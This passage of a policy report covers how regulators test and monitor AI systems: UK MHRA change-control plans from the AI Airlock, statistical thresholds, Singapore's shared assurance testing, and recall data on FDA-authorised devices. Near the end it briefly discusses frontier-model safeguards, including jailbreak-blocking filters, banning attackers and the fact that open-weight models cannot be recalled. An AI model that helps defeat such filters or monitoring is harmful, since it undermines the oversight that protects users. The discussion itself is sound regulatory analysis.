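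The EU's AI Act also requires no new assessment for changes that the provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not say how detailed the definition must be. When the AI Airlock studied plans for predefined changes, UK law did not provide for them. A draft amendment published in 2026 would let an approved body authorise a plan as part of a product's technical documentation, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. In March, MHRA (2026) expected the new rules to take effect in 2027. They would not cover Class I devices, whose makers do not need an approved body's permission.

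### The AI Airlock's advice on thresholds, triggers and rollback

The Airlock's most detailed plan was for Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that summarises patients' records when they leave hospital. The plan covered changes to the prompts, the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring settings. For each, the team defined what would trigger the change, what evidence it needed and who had to sign it off. A change could not go ahead until the new version passed checks on measures such as hallucinations and completeness. Staff would monitor the same measures after release, so a bad result then could also stop a planned update.

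The MHRA recommends that manufacturers state in every plan which measurements, at which levels, will allow, pause or end a planned change. It also wants future guidance to cover *rollback*, returning to the previous version when an update goes wrong. Rollback is quick only if the firm has kept the old version working, which may be difficult when another company supplies the language model and retires it.

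Thresholds are hard to set. Octopath, the Airlock product that looks for cancer in tissue samples, had a sensitivity of about 91%, but it varied noticeably from week to week. Suppose a hospital checks 100 samples that contain cancer each week and pauses updates whenever sensitivity falls below 88%. Even if the true rate stayed at 91%, chance would cause a pause in about one week in nine, or six times a year. If the hospital instead checked 400 samples once a month, chance would cause a pause in less than one month in 50, but the hospital could take weeks longer to notice a real decline. This supports the MHRA's advice to base thresholds on harm to patients as well as on statistics.

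Deciding which changes a plan may cover is harder still. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* asks whether a plan could include upgrading the summariser from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4.6. The Safe Summarisation team thought the answer might depend on whether the new model belongs to the same family and reasons in a similar way. Those criteria seem unreliable, because two versions of Claude Mythos Preview got different results on the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges.

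A change can also be significant when the model stays the same. The makers of DeepX AI, which assesses skin lesions, explored whether a plan could let doctors gradually stop confirming its results. Patients would lose a safeguard, and the device might move to a higher risk class. The MHRA concluded that the type of technical change is not enough on its own to determine how significant a change is.

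### Reusing evidence and tools

Agencies often buy the same products, so they can save time by sharing the testing. FedRAMP does this for cloud security. Singapore has tried it for AI applications, mostly by sharing methods. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms in 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare, and that 12 of the 17 were for the organisations' own staff.

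Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, spread over two to four weeks, and most testers used a few hundred test cases. A system that passes 300 cases without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1%, so tests of this size suit a customer service chatbot better than a medical tool. Fourteen of the tests used language models as judges and 13 used human reviewers. Human review alone is too slow for large tests, so AI Verify Foundation recommends calibrating AI judges against people.

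Participants found running tests easy compared with knowing which to run and how to interpret the results. They spent so long on these questions that they had little time left for testing. No existing dataset fitted their purpose, so they rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check applications open to the public for harmful content. An agency can therefore reuse another's advice on designing a test, but it will probably need its own data.

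The permanent sandbox that followed allows up to three months for testing. Under the terms in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), participants publish how they tested an application and what difficulties they had, but the results stay confidential and regulators do not certify anything. This probably encourages firms to join, but the next buyer of the same product cannot see the results and may have to test it again. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports a total of 30 tested applications by May 2026, apparently including the pilot's 17, since the latest group added 13. Singapore has since begun to accredit testing firms, which could save buyers from checking each tester's competence. It has also proposed an international standard to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's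 *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

National institutes can also test together, as the British and American ones did with an Anthropic model in 2024. Joint testing means a developer has fewer separate requests to answer, and each institute can contribute what it does best. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives* describes a joint testing report that Singapore and Japan released in February 2025 through the international network of AI safety institutes.

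Open-source software reduces the work of setting up a test. The UK institute's Inspect lets testers write an evaluation once and run it on many language models, while NIST's Dioptra helps them run and record repeatable experiments on machine-learning models. MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox spares agencies without enough computing power from buying their own machines. A shared cyber range could save even more time, since building Zero Energy took far longer than running it.

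Agencies that share one test may all miss the same fault. Suppose ten agencies use one product, and any single test has a 60% chance of catching a particular fault. If they share one test, they will miss the fault 40% of the time. If they ran ten independent tests between them and shared the results, they would miss it about once in 10,000 times, but they would do ten times the work. Two independent tests would reduce the chance of missing it to 16%. Real tests overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but a second team with its own methods is probably worth paying for when many agencies depend on one product.

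The UK's draft device rules would let some products enter the market based on approval abroad, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform*. Patients could get these products sooner, but they would also be exposed to the foreign regulator's mistakes, and a device that works well in American hospitals may do worse with British equipment or patients.

### Monitoring after release, with power to withdraw

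Monitoring after release doesn't delay a system's launch, and it shows how the system performs in real conditions. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recall events, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. That share is somewhat inflated because newer devices had not yet had time for later recalls, but it still suggests that monitoring is most valuable early on.

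Recall figures include only the faults that somebody noticed. If staff recognise one harmful error in ten, an average of about ten will happen before the first report, and if they recognise one in 200, about 200 will. These averages don't depend on how common the errors are, though rare errors take longer to accumulate.

A gradual loss of accuracy is especially easy to miss. *AEGIS* explains that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it because it is not a reportable event. British rules in force since June 2025 require more active monitoring of devices, but MHRA says they still assume that changes are distinct and detectable. Airlock participants suggested watching how long clinicians spend reviewing an AI's output and how much they edit it. A fall in both might be harmless, as with rising agreement in the FAMOS trial, so a hospital would still need to check a sample of cases.

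Someone must also be able to act on the results of monitoring. The UK commission recommended stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including fines. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at scale. If it does not, monitoring would not make up for shorter testing before release.

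Withdrawing a system limits only future harm, so monitoring is a good substitute for testing only when people can detect harm quickly and repair it.

### Which methods suit which systems

Most facilities will need to combine these methods. The table applies them to a tool that summarises office documents, a tool that diagnoses disease, and a frontier model with strong cyber abilities.

| Method | Document summariser | Diagnostic tool | Frontier model |
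|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of testing | Days or weeks | Months, with an independent assessor | Deep tests, built before the model arrives |
| Limited use | One team first | A few hospitals, with doctors confirming results | Trusted defenders first |
| Changes agreed in advance | New prompts and models | Retraining for the same purpose | Safeguards, but not new models |
| Reused evidence | Test methods and software | Foreign approvals, with local checks | Joint tests and shared ranges |
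| Monitoring | Main safeguard | Essential, but slow | Too late to undo a serious attack |

Staff who use an AI summariser have the original document and can correct mistakes if they check. An agency could spend two weeks testing the summariser on a few hundred documents, give it to one team, and later plant errors in its summaries to see whether people were still reading carefully. The same software would need much more testing in a hospital, where the next doctor might read only the summary.

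If the diagnostic tool misses a cancer, hospitals may not find out for months, so they would need to follow up patients or get a second diagnosis for a sample of them. A large total number of cases can also include too few from one group to reveal a problem. If 5% of patients have darker skin, 3,000 cases include only 150 of them, and even if the tool made no errors in those 150, its true error rate for that group could still be 2%. An assessor might want extra cases from that group before letting doctors stop confirming the tool's results.

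A frontier model may gain abilities that nobody predicted, so developers cannot list them in advance. But a developer and a government could still agree on a plan for updating the model's safeguards. The plan might let a new filter go live immediately if it blocks every jailbreak in a fixed test set and refuses no more than an agreed share of harmless requests. After the filter goes live, monitoring could help the developer find and ban attackers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so its deepest tests have to come first, even if users wait longer.
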